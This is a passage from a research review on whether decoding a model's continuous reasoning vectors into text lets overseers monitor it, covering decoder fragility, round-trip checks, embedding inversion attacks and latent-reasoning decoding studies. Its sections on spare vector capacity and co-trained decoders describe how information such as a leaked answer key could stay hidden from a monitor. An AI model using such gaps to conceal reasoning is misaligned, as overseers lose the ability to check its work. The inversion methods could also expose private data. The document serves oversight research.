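These domains are narrow. ProsQA and Blocksworld are synthetic, with a restricted range of sentences, and GSM8K's steps are mostly symbols. CommonsenseQA is the most varied of the four, but the dataset was too small to train the encoder and decoder, so the researchers used about 100,000 educational web documents instead. They note that a larger space of language makes the task harder. Even at 98.5%, errors accumulate over a long solution. If errors were independent, the chance of reading ten steps without a mistake would be 0.985¹⁰, or about 86%.

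There is also no such score for contextual embeddings, because the encoder never reads the step that the decoder has to write, so there is no original to compare with the output. But in Continuous mode, the plain contextual version beat the semantic one on all four reasoning tasks, so a developer would be less likely to use semantic embeddings, which have the best evidence of faithful reconstruction.

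### Fragility

A predicted vector will nearly always be slightly off, so it matters what the decoder does with a vector that is almost right. Barrault and colleagues call a piece of text fragile if a small change to its vector changes the decoded text a lot. For a text w with vector x, they define:

noisy vector = denormalize(√(1 − α) · normalize(x) + √α · ε)

fragility(w) = −E[score(w, decode(noisy vector))]

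ε is random Gaussian noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much is added. Normalizing the vector first puts its coordinates on a similar scale. At α = 0.1 the original vector has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32, and at α = 0.5 both have a weight of 0.71. The score measures how similar the decoded text is to w, and E averages it over many draws of α and ε. The minus sign gives more fragile texts a higher value. If similarity is scored from 0 to 1, fragility ranges from −1, for a text recovered perfectly at every noise level, to 0, for a text never even partly recovered.

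Barrault and colleagues applied this to 50 million pieces of text at nine noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. They scored similarity with BLEU and with a separate embedding model, mGTE, which is more tolerant of paraphrase. BLEU fell faster than the mGTE score as noise increased, probably because noise disturbs the wording before the general meaning.

Fragility depended heavily on the decoder. Given the same vectors, the decoder fine-tuned on noisy vectors lost accuracy much more slowly than the original as noise increased. Long sentences scored only 1–2% lower on BLEU than short ones without noise, but they deteriorated noticeably faster with it. Splitting a long sentence doesn't always help, because a cut in the wrong place can leave pieces that are more fragile than the whole.

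The most fragile 5% consisted largely of web links, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries and text that mixes languages. Short technical phrases were also more fragile than everyday phrases of similar length. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR's training data contained little of this material, or that its tokenizer handles it badly. This material is probably also fragile because it has little redundancy. If noise damages the vector for "She opened her umbrella", the decoder can narrow down the last word because few words fit after "opened her", whereas the first four digits of an account number don't help it predict the fifth.

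Developers have a reason to train less on fragile sentences, which would make this problem worse. Barrault and colleagues suggest using fragility to filter training data, and in one experiment they gave fragile sentences less weight in the LCM's loss. The model's accuracy at telling the real next sentence from others rose slightly, from 75.4% to 76.5% on web pages, though they didn't use the method for their larger model. A model trained this way would get the least practice at predicting exact strings, which an overseer may most need to read correctly.

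### Code, amounts and names

Suppose a model that manages a company's accounts forms a vector for "Pay 4,150 euros to account 88213". The decoder might output "Pay 4,510 euros to account 88231". An overseer would learn that the model is planning a payment, but couldn't rely on the amount or the recipient.

SONAR's geometry suggests that such slips are a risk. In Duquenne and colleagues' matching test, the encoder failed to find the right English translation in 1.4% of cases when the alternatives were ordinary sentences, and in 15.2% when they included near-copies with altered names, numbers or causes. If two sentences that differ only in a number lie close together, a small error in a predicted vector can turn one into the other. Names may survive better when they are familiar or the rest of the sentence gives clues to them, as with the diabetes researcher. There are fewer clues to an unusual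 supplier's name or a username.

Code probably survives the round trip less well. Changing `>` to `>=` adds only one character but can introduce a security flaw, and a decoder that paraphrases can break a program. Outsiders who reconstruct text without the official decoder have similar trouble. In an example from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), a one-line function for adding two numbers came back with renamed variables and a broken return statement.

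Meta's newer embedding space should reduce these problems. Janeiro and colleagues trained it on code and mathematical expressions, and used near-copies of sentences as difficult wrong answers. On the 200-language matching test with altered details, its error rate was 6.1%, compared with 15.3% for SONAR. That test measures the encoder, however, and they point out that the quality of decoded text also depends on the decoder's training and capacity.

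For now, an overseer would do better to take exact values from the model's actions. A payment request has to contain the real amount, and a saved program has to contain the real code, however the model arrived at them. Decoded vectors are more useful for learning the purpose and context of an action, such as whether the model's reasoning treated the payment as authorized.

### Vectors that match no sentence

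So far every vector has come from a real text, with or without noise. Barrault and colleagues describe the vectors of all possible sentences (up to some length) as "a cloud of points" in SONAR space, with gaps between them. A model's prediction can fall into a gap. To detect this, they measure how far the prediction x̂ is from the vector x of the sentence that really came next, then decode the prediction, encode the resulting text and measure again:

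before = ‖x̂ − x‖²

after = ‖encode(decode(x̂)) − x‖²

If x̂ is already close to the vector of a real sentence, decoding it and encoding the result should change it little. If x̂ lies in a gap between such vectors, the decoder still has to choose a sentence, and encoding that sentence gives a different vector.

On ROC-stories, a collection of five-sentence stories, the Base-LCM, trained with squared error, scored 0.177 before the round trip and 0.237 after it (lower is better). The Two-Tower diffusion model scored 0.233 and 0.231, so the Base-LCM led only before the round trip.

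The earlier rain story shows why. Say the vectors for "She opened her umbrella" and "The referee stopped the match" are 0.48 apart in squared distance, and each sentence is equally likely to come next. The Base-LCM does best by predicting the midpoint, which is 0.12 from both. If the decoder turns the midpoint into the umbrella sentence, the re-encoded vector will be right half the time and 0.48 away the other half, which averages 0.24. A model that had picked one sentence would score 0.24 both before and after decoding and re-encoding.

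The real results follow the same pattern, but the Base-LCM's distance rose by about a third instead of doubling. A smaller rise is expected when there are more than two possible continuations and the predictions are imperfect. On web pages, Wikipedia and books, the Base-LCM's distance rose by 0.054 to 0.057, while the Two-Tower model's stayed the same or fell slightly.

These two distances are measured from the true next sentence, so they show only indirectly how far decoding moved the vector. For one version of the Two-Tower model, trained with a wider range of noise, the distance fell from 0.307 to 0.265 on web pages. Its vectors also changed a good deal, but the change brought them closer to the true sentence. An overseer watching a model at work doesn't know the true next sentence, so a more practical measure would compare the prediction with its own round trip, ‖encode(decode(x̂)) −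 x̂‖².

### Fluent text from a bad vector

The decoder has no output that means "this vector matches no sentence". Its probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, so it always has a most likely token to write. Given the midpoint in the rain example, it might start with "She" and finish the sentence about the umbrella, partly because the vector supports that sentence and partly because it is ordinary English. The overseer would then read a definite statement that doesn't mention the referee.

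Li's experiments show that a model reading vectors can write fluently while missing much of the content. Li trained a version of Llama 3 8B to continue a passage from only a series of vectors representing it. Its continuations were as natural as human writing, measured by how predictable they were to another language model (11.78 against 11.95 for human writing, where lower means more predictable). But it correctly supplied the exact last word of a passage only 10.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the original Llama reading the text itself. With vectors from an unrelated passage, it was still right 5.5% of the time.

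The missing words may still have been in the vectors. When Li used the autoencoder's own decoder to turn vectors back into text and gave that text to Llama, accuracy was 72.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because here Li encoded each chunk of text separately. Even so, if one model can't extract a detail from a vector, that is poor evidence that the vector has lost it.

Bad vectors sometimes decode into ungrammatical text. In Dragunov and colleagues' tests on children's stories, GPT-4o gave the squared-error LCM 2.1 out of 10 for grammar and the diffusion LCM 3.9, compared with 7.1 for SONAR-LLM. An overseer can tell from garbled output that something has gone wrong. The problem is harder to detect when a vector is far enough from any sentence's vector to be misleading but close enough for the decoder to write something sensible.

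A round trip could help catch it. Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, found that some dimensions of SONAR vectors are especially sensitive to disturbance. They built an accurate detector of decoding failures by checking whether repeated encoding and decoding gives consistent results. An overseer could apply the same idea to a reasoning model and distrust any decoded sentence that, when encoded again, gives a vector far from the original.

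It is uncertain how well this check would transfer. It suits the LCM best, because training pulls its vectors towards SONAR's own. SONAR-LLM's vectors don't have to match the encoder's, so the check could raise alarms constantly. The check also can't distinguish harmless leftovers from information that the model uses and the decoder ignores.

### Noise during reasoning

An error in one vector matters more if the model builds later steps on it. Hwang and colleagues tested this by adding random noise with 50% probability while their contextual model with the contrastive loss solved problems from GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. In Discretized mode, where each step passes through text, they added the noise to either the model's input vector or its output vector. In Continuous mode, they added it to the predicted vector that feeds the next step.

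Accuracy fell less in discretized mode on both tasks. It also fell faster on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA, perhaps because a small error in a number does more damage than a small error in a commonsense statement.

Decoding each step into text and encoding it again can remove small errors. If noise nudges the vector for "3 × 400 = 1200", the decoder will probably still write "3 × 400 = 1200", and the encoder will turn that into a clean vector for the next step. In Continuous mode the error stays in the vector, and several small errors can add up. With too much noise, the decoder might write "3 × 400 = 1300" instead. The model's next step would then use the wrong figure, but the overseer could see that same figure in the text.

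This gives developers a reason besides oversight to keep a text step. Hwang and colleagues suggest adding such steps at critical points to combine the stability of text with the flexibility of vectors. But the incentive is weaker than it first appears. Without added noise, Discretized mode scored higher on CommonsenseQA (40.3% against 35.5%) but slightly lower on GSM8K (37.1% against 38.3%), and it takes more compute. The noise was also artificial. A trained model's own errors may be less random, and the model may have learned to tolerate them.

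### Training the decoder with the model

Training the decoder along with the reasoning model can recover more exact details. Dragunov and colleagues tried this with a SONAR-LLM of 1.3 billion parameters. Unfreezing the decoder lowered the model's prediction loss by more than 10%, but didn't significantly improve its summaries. They then fine-tuned the model to find a number hidden in a long text and repeat it exactly. It succeeded 21.6% of the time with the frozen decoder and 41% with the unfrozen one. They conclude that unfreezing is unnecessary for ordinary prose but can help with numbers, mathematics and code.

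That creates a problem for an overseer who relies on the original decoder. What follows is inference from how the training works, since these experiments measured performance and not oversight. When Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned their decoder, it learned to read vectors from a fixed encoder, so the meaning of each vector stayed put. Janeiro and colleagues likewise kept the encoder frozen while fine-tuning theirs. But if SONAR-LLM's decoder can change too, it and the model can settle on a new code, as in SIM-CoT. The model can alter its vectors in any reversible way R, as long as the decoder learns to undo it:

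new decoder(R(x̂)) = old decoder(R⁻¹(R(x̂))) = old decoder(x̂)

The words are identical, so the loss is too. Suppose R swaps whatever distinguishes "Tuesday" from "Thursday". When the model's vector represents Tuesday, the new decoder will write "Tuesday", but the original decoder will write "Thursday" in a well-formed sentence.

A swap that neat is unlikely, because training starts from a decoder that already works and changes it gradually, and the model still learns from input vectors that come from the frozen SONAR encoder. More plausibly, the vectors would drift a little, mostly for numbers and symbols. The original decoder was weakest on these, which gave the developer a reason to unfreeze it.

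An overseer could keep both versions of the decoder and run them on the same vectors. If they disagree about an amount or a name, the original can no longer be trusted to read the model. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both decoders may ignore the same part of the vector.

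## Inversion attacks: recovering text from embeddings

SONAR comes with a decoder, but most embedding models don't, because their developers built them for search. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its documents typically stores an embedding of each passage in a database, often on another firm's servers. The software finds relevant passages by looking for embeddings close to that of the user's question. Inversion attacks, which reconstruct a text from its embedding alone, show that storing private documents as embeddings often doesn't protect them. Many companies have assumed it does, because people can't read a text from a list of numbers.

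An overseer with authorized access wants to read the vectors a model reasons with, much as an attacker wants to recover text from embeddings. Inversion attacks succeed on embeddings that nobody designed for decoding, which is some evidence that the overseer could succeed too, but weaker evidence than the attacks' success rates suggest.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced the best-known attack, vec2text. The attacker has a target vector e and can send any text to the encoder φ and get its embedding back, but can't see inside the encoder. The aim is to find the text x whose embedding is most similar to the target:

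x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Nobody can try every possible text, so Morris and colleagues trained two language models to do the search. The first writes an initial guess from the target vector. The second improves it, in a loop:

1. Embed the current guess.
2. Subtract its embedding from the target vector.
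3. Give the correction model the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and have it write a better guess.
4. Repeat.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German artist, Nabo Gass, that gave a date and place of birth.

| Round | Date in the guess | Place in the guess | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
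| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | 1.00 |

The fourth guess is exactly right, and the third lacks only a comma. The second gets the day and town wrong, but its similarity also rounds to 0.99. An overseer who used similarity as a measure of confidence could easily accept that guess.

Vec2text exactly recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages that were cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base, an open search model. The attack used 50 rounds of correction and kept several candidate texts at each round. With an OpenAI encoder, it exactly recovered 60.9% of texts at 32 tokens and 8.0% at about 81 tokens.

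Most of the attack's accuracy comes from the correction loop. On the Wikipedia passages, the initial guess was never exactly right and had a BLEU score of 31.9, compared with 97.3 after the full search. When Morris and colleagues ran 50 rounds without multiple candidates, the correction model got 52.0% of texts exactly right if it was given the embedding of its latest guess and 4.2% if it wasn't. The starting point made little difference. After 20 rounds, the attack recovered 50.0% of texts when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from its own first guess, which is good evidence that the information came from the vector and not from a lucky guess.

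### Length, domain and noise

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the attack with the models Morris and colleagues had released and reproduced both original results. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages embedded with OpenAI's encoder.

Seputis and colleagues also found that the attack is sensitive to text length in both directions. For 32-token texts embedded with OpenAI's encoder, Morris and colleagues had used a separate model, which they never released. When Seputis and colleagues used the released 128-token model on such texts, it recovered 4.8% of them exactly, compared with 60.9% for the original 32-token model. A model trained on long texts therefore can't be relied on to read short ones, which is a problem for an overseer whose model reasons in steps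 of very different lengths.

Scores also drop on unfamiliar subjects. On biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, Morris and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 22.8, while Seputis and colleagues got 8.6. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used different model versions and smaller samples, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Passwords are a useful test because a decoder can't complete most of them from its knowledge of English. Against OpenAI's encoder, the attack recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The version for GTR-base recovered none. Some embeddings evidently preserve strings with little meaning, but whether an attacker can extract them depends on the encoder and how the attack model was trained.

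Small disturbances do a lot of damage. Morris and colleagues added random noise to each embedding, scaled by a factor λ:

noisy embedding = φ(x) + λ · ε

At λ = 0.01, search results got only about 2% worse, while the BLEU of the recovered text fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern, and a similar one when they rounded each number in the vector to 8 bits. On one collection of texts, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 with no change in search quality. A vector's rough position is enough for search, but vec2text relies on fine differences to recover the wording.

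A vector that a model predicts resembles a noisy embedding, so an attack trained on exact embeddings might recover the topic of a reasoning step but get the details wrong. Morris and colleagues point out that training the attack on noisy vectors could help, as it did for SONAR's decoder.

### Attacks that need less access

Vec2text needs millions of examples and constant access to the encoder. Later attacks work with less, though they usually recover less of the wording.

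Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, start from a decoder that the attacker has trained on public text for an encoder of the attacker's own. The attacker then needs a few leaked texts together with their embeddings from the victim's encoder. For each leaked text i, the attacker has the victim's vector, vᵢ, and can compute a vector aᵢ with the attacker's own encoder. A single matrix W translates from one space to the other, and the attacker finds it by least squares:

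W = argmin Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

To read a new vector v, the attacker decodes vW. With 1,000 leaked examples, the recovered texts had ROUGE-L scores of 38 to 46 out of 100, depending on the encoder. Part of the loss comes from the decoder, which scored only 54 on embeddings from its own encoder. With a single leaked example, the score was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, though Chen and colleagues call the attack partially successful.

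ALGEN needs examples that resemble the target text. When *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave ALGEN 1,000 examples from one dataset and tested it on search passages and medical papers, it scored only 14 to 16. The paper's own attack uses no leaked examples. A language model proposes the text word by word, and the attacker sends some of the candidates to the victim's encoder to see which bring the embedding closer to the target embedding. This attack scored 17 to 26, still well short of a reliable transcript.

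ZSinvert, from 2025, also works on any encoder without special training. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), a language model drafts a text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, guided by how similar the draft's embedding is to the target embedding. The method recovers a text's key content better than its exact wording.

Raelijohn and colleagues compared the main attacks and found that every one needs either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. These can be hard for an attacker to get, but a developer overseeing its own sentence-space model already has the encoder and can produce as many pairs of texts and vectors as it needs.

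### Exact wording and meaning

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* later applied vec2text to newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. The results below are for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, with 800 texts of each kind. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words in context, so near-synonyms also raise the score.

| Kind of text | Exact match | BLEU | BERTScore |
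|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 63.3 | 97.9 |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 41.3 | 95.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 25.2 | 91.5 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 33.3 | 90.7 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 16.3 | 67.7 |

Exact match ignores capitalization and leading and trailing spaces. By that measure, the attack failed on about three-quarters of the general instructions, but the BERTScore of 95.1 suggests that most of the failed reconstructions were close to the original text. That may be enough for an overseer who wants to know what a reasoning step is about.

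Neither measure shows whether the attack recovered the important facts. BERTScore can stay high when one number is wrong, and the study didn't separately count how many names or numbers the attack recovered. It also didn't test the attack with the wrong vector or no vector, so it can't show how much of each text came from the vector and how much from the decoder's tendency to produce likely sentences. The health-related instructions may have scored best partly because many follow stock patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...".

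Earlier work on medical records gives a better idea of which details can be recovered. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on 32-token hospital notes with invented patient names. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. In one inexact recovery, vec2text changed the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson". Specialist descriptions and phrases with exact times were among the hardest details to recover.

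Sometimes an attacker can learn a fact without reconstructing the sentence that contains it. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can't query the victim's encoder and has 8,000 leaked examples. Their method builds a substitute encoder, trains a decoder for it and uses that decoder on the victim's vectors. It reconstructed general text poorly, with ROUGE-L scores of about 10 to 22 out of 100, but identified sensitive attributes such as age, sex and disease in hospital notes with 80% to 99% accuracy. An overseer with a specific question, such as whether a step mentions the answer key, may therefore not need good reconstruction.

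### From stored documents to reasoning

Every result so far starts from a text that someone wrote, which an encoder then turned into a vector. The researchers have the original text, so they can count how many words the attack got right.

Continuous thoughts have no such text. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a study of misaligned reasoning in these models, describes them as having "no inherent textual interpretation". Training doesn't directly supervise them either, as *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes. If a tool decoded the first thought on the problem about John as "3 × 400 = 1200", that would be a reasonable first step, but anyone could have guessed it from the question, and there would be no original text to check it against.

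Vec2text's loop also requires embedding each guess. Coconut has no encoder that turns a sentence into a continuous thought, so the attacker has nothing to compare with the target. ALGEN has a similar problem because fitting its translation matrix requires matching texts and vectors. An overseer could pair each thought with the written step it replaced in training, but fitting a matrix to those pairs assumes that the thought represents that step, which is what the overseer is trying to find out.

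The attacks carry over better to the LCM, since its training pulls each predicted vector towards the SONAR embedding of a real sentence. An overseer could run the loop with SONAR's encoder to search for the sentence whose embedding is closest to the prediction. This would give a second reading to compare with the official decoder's, and a measure of how closely the sentence's embedding matches the predicted vector.

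Even there, the overseer lacks the attacker's best signal of success. Morris and colleagues argue that if the embedding of an attacker's guess reaches a similarity of 1 with the target, the guess is almost certainly the original text, because different texts rarely share an embedding. But a predicted vector may not match any sentence, so if the search stops at 0.95, the overseer can't easily tell whether it has missed a better sentence or none exists.

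#### Recovering the prompt instead of the reasoning

Some attacks work on a language model's hidden states, which seems closer to what an overseer of latent reasoning needs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different input texts produce different hidden states in Transformer language models. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs the exact input from the hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, describes recovery as having "a single correct answer".

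That answer is the text the model read. For a model solving the problem about John, a perfect inversion would return that problem, which the overseer already has. If the prompt also contained a leaked answer key, the inversion would return the key whether the model had copied from it or ignored it, so the overseer would still have to find out what the model did with it.

The same gap affects thoughts that do correspond to a reasoning step. A thought may have lost part of the problem, such as the number of books, with no visible sign. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) points out that the final output can still look plausible, because the model's later steps usually read the original question along with the thought. Even if a tool recovers a complete and sensible line of reasoning, the model may have reached its answer some other way. *What Matters for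 Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) raises this limitation about existing methods for recovering whole traces.

Ferreira and colleagues list turning vectors back into text, for example with trained decoders, as one way to monitor latent reasoning. Inversion attacks make it more plausible that such methods can recover detailed text from a single vector. But the vectors in these experiments weren't produced by reasoning, so the experiments don't test whether the recovered text describes a model's reasoning.

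### How much a vector can hold

Even a perfectly recovered sentence may be only part of what a vector contains. Consider a sentence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Choosing one token out of 128,000 takes log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits, so the sentence carries at most:

20 × log₂(128,000) ≈ 340 bits

A vector of 1,024 numbers, the size SONAR uses, stored at 16 bits each, has a raw storage of:

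1,024 × 16 = 16,384 bits

That is about 48 times as much as the sentence needs. Real sentences need far fewer than 340 bits, because some words are easy to predict from the others.

However, a vector can usefully carry much less information than its raw storage size suggests. Most of those bits specify small differences between numbers, but a model can only use differences that are large enough to survive noise and that it has learned to respond to. Sentence encoders also place texts with similar meanings close together, which leaves less room to distinguish their wording.

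Information theory gives a rough idea of the effect of noise. The most information that one number can reliably carry through random Gaussian noise is:

bits per number = ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

In the fragility test on SONAR, the signal has nine times the power of the noise at α = 0.1. The formula then gives a limit of 1.66 bits per number, or about 1,700 bits for the whole vector. At α = 0.5, where signal and noise are equally strong, the limit is 512 bits. These limits assume an ideal code, which SONAR is not. But even 512 bits is more than the 340 needed for the sentence, so a vector could in principle preserve both a readable sentence and something else despite the noise.

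Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a language model can reproduce from one vector. They froze the model's weights, placed an adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector until the model could predict the text from it. They tuned a new vector from scratch for each text. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens, predicting at least 99% of tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

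A language model can predict a lot of a book without help, so Kuratov and colleagues also tried random sequences of words. Llama still managed 792 tokens. They then measured the vector's own contribution as the drop in the model's uncertainty about the text:

information gain = H(text) − H(text given the vector)

H is the number of bits needed to specify the text using the model's predictions. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average gain was about 2,120 bits on books and 2,265 bits on random words. Each of the model's vectors has 2,048 numbers, which take up 32,768 bits, so the model could use only about 6% or 7% of the raw storage, but the gain is still several times the 340 bits in the example above. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens. A model that reasons in several continuous thoughts could therefore have room for much more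 than one extra sentence.

Nobody has shown that a reasoning model produces vectors like these. Kuratov and colleagues found each one through a long search that used the target text, whereas a reasoning model has to compute its vectors as it goes. The researchers note that ordinary encoders, which also work in one pass, typically can't losslessly compress more than about ten tokens into a vector. Eight tokens need at most 136 bits, so limited capacity can't explain why SONAR often fails to reproduce even that many exactly.

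Spare capacity is also not evidence of hidden reasoning, since much of it may hold only rounding errors or details that later steps ignore. But if it did hold hidden reasoning, the recovered sentence would look the same to an overseer. For example, a vector could decode to "3 × 400 = 1200" and also record that the answer key lists 60. An inversion method trained to produce one likely sentence would probably omit the key.

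## Decoding studies: readable steps inside continuous reasoning

When researchers decode the vectors a model produces while solving a problem, they have no original text to compare the result with. They have to judge it in other ways, such as by checking whether the decoded steps make sense, match a known solution, or change as expected when the problem changes.

### Sentences from the middle of a step

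Hwang and colleagues built a tool called SentenceLens for their sentence-space models. The decoder normally takes the vector that the model outputs at each reasoning step. SentenceLens also gives the decoder hidden states from earlier layers, so a reader can see how a sentence forms between one step and the next.

Their main example uses GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, in Continuous mode. The question is why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options include having fun, seeing the fish and catching fish. While the model computes the first step, layer 19 decodes to a remark about eating and energy levels, and layer 22 to the idea that hungry people try to relieve their hunger. The finished vector decodes to a sentence about hungry people doing something "that requires sustenance". The next three steps decode to descriptions of fishing as an activity for people who enjoy the outdoors,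 something people do for fun, and a common recreation. The model then answers "catching fish".

Those sentences support the answer "have fun". The reason for the model's actual answer appears only between steps three and four, where layers 9 and 21 both decode to "The act of catching fish provides a direct source of food." An overseer who decoded only the finished vectors would have predicted the wrong answer.

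A model trained to write its reasoning gave the same answer with a clearer argument. It wrote that hungry people look for food, that fishing usually results in catching fish, and that catching fish is a common reason to go. It then weakened the argument slightly by adding that seeing the fish is a primary motivation.

Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate decoded and written chains from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, conciseness, interpretability and soundness, regardless of the final answer. The decoded chains mostly scored above 3 but scored lower than the written ones. The gap was largest for soundness, meaning whether the reasoning is valid and factually accurate.

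Low soundness could mean that the model reasons badly or that the decoder decodes its reasoning badly. The accuracy figures suggest a decoding problem. With the smallest GPT-2, the same kind of model answered 35.5% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for written reasoning and 23.3% for no reasoning. If the vectors help as much as written steps do, they probably contain something useful that the decoded sentences leave out. But a model can also get a multiple-choice question right for poor reasons. Rating chains from Discretized mode, where the model takes its own decoded sentences as input, could help separate the two explanations. If those chains were equally unsound, decoding errors couldn't be the whole problem.

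The sentences decoded from middle layers call for extra caution because the decoder was not trained to decode those layers. The sentence about energy levels may therefore be weak evidence of what layer 19 was doing.

SentenceLens can still give an overseer useful warnings. In another example, a question asks what men's hair begins to do as they age, causing a receding hairline. The decoded steps mention lower hair volume and a thinning hairline, and the model wrongly chooses "thin out" over "fall out". A third question asks why someone would take a bus to work. Layer 20 decodes to a sentence about commuting before the model has finished its first step, and the model eventually answers "commute". Hwang and colleagues treat such early answers as a possible way to save computation, but they also make it unclear to an overseer what the later steps are for.

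### Do the models need their continuous thoughts?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied that question in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* for Coconut and CODI, which feed back hidden states and have no sentence decoder. They used each design to train GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B, always with six continuous thoughts. The tasks were GSM8K maths problems and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, ProsQA and PrOntoQA.

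Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning off after zero to five thoughts and compared the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. Suppose a model gives its final answer after two thoughts, a different answer after three, and its final answer again from the fourth thought on. It then needed four of its six thoughts, or 67%. For models that reason in words, they removed whole written steps instead. The table gives the average share of the reasoning each model needed before its answer stopped changing.

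| Task | Written reasoning (GPT-2 / Llama) | Coconut (GPT-2 / Llama) | CODI (GPT-2 / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.3% / 90.6% | 69.0% / 22.5% | 53.6% / 37.7% |
| ProsQA | 97.7% / 74.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 0.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 47.1% / 54.7% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models' answers were nearly always fixed before the first thought. In a second test that supports this finding, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced every thought with the average for its position, which removes anything specific to the problem. Accuracy moved by at most 0.2 percentage points on the logic puzzles but fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on GSM8K.

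*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) independently reports the same result. Removing all the thoughts lowered Coconut's score on ProsQA by at most one point in four pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

Hao and colleagues' own results suggested that Coconut's good scores on ProsQA came mostly from its training. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer immediately, reason in words or reason in continuous thoughts. With the same training data, Coconut did no better with continuous thoughts than with an immediate answer on either logic task, and CODI's results differed by at most 0.4 points. PrOntoQA may not require logic, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every puzzle in it can be solved by following, at each fork, the category that the question mentions most often.

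An overseer who decoded the thoughts on these tasks might find the answer but no record of how the model reached it, because the model worked it out while reading the question.

GSM8K is a better but imperfect test. The models with three modes scored between 2.4 points lower and 5.9 points higher with continuous thoughts than when answering immediately, so even on maths the benefit depends on how the model was trained. The decoding experiments use separately trained models, whose accuracy did depend on the thoughts.

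### Reading numbers from a thought

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decode the thoughts with vocabulary projection. Take a final-layer hidden state h, apply the model's usual last normalization (LN), and multiply by the matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(U · LN(h))

A model normally uses this calculation to choose its next word. Here the overseer applies it to a state that the model feeds back to itself instead of a word, then looks at the ten most likely tokens.

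In one GSM8K problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. For each state of the GPT-2 version of Coconut, in order, the table shows the relevant numbers and their ranks in the list. The seventh state comes just after the six thoughts.

| State | Relevant numbers | Matching part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
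| 1 | 3 (2nd), 10 (3rd) | 10 × 3 |
| 2 | 30 (1st) | = 30 |
| 3 | none | |
| 4 | 5 (2nd), 8 (3rd) | 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 40 (1st) | = 40 |
| 6 | 30 (2nd) | 30 + … |
| 7 | 70 (1st) | = 70 |

This looks much like a person's working, but the lists also contain numbers that the solution doesn't use, such as 20 and 300 in the second state, and they rarely contain operators such as plus or times. Someone who already knows the solution can easily pick out the right numbers, so a few good examples are weak evidence.

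### Searching for a known solution

To test this on more than a thousand problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from the answer:

1. Check that the solution's final answer is among the top ten tokens where the model gives its answer.
2. Look for the numbers that the last step combines, in the top-ten lists of earlier states.
3. If one of those numbers is itself the result of a step, look for that step's numbers in states that come earlier still.
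4. Count the solution as found only if every number turns up in a possible order.

Many problems have more than one correct solution, so the search tries all the known ones. A strict version requires every number to appear in the model's states, and a lenient version also accepts numbers that appear in the question.

| Problems the model got right | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
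| Coconut on Llama, and CODI on both models | 8–17% | 65–71% |

Outside the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the thoughts mostly contain intermediate results and not the numbers used to compute them. For a typical two-step solution, the lenient search only has to find one number in the thoughts, the result of the first step. So the search recovers a series of results from most of these models, and the overseer has to work out the operations.

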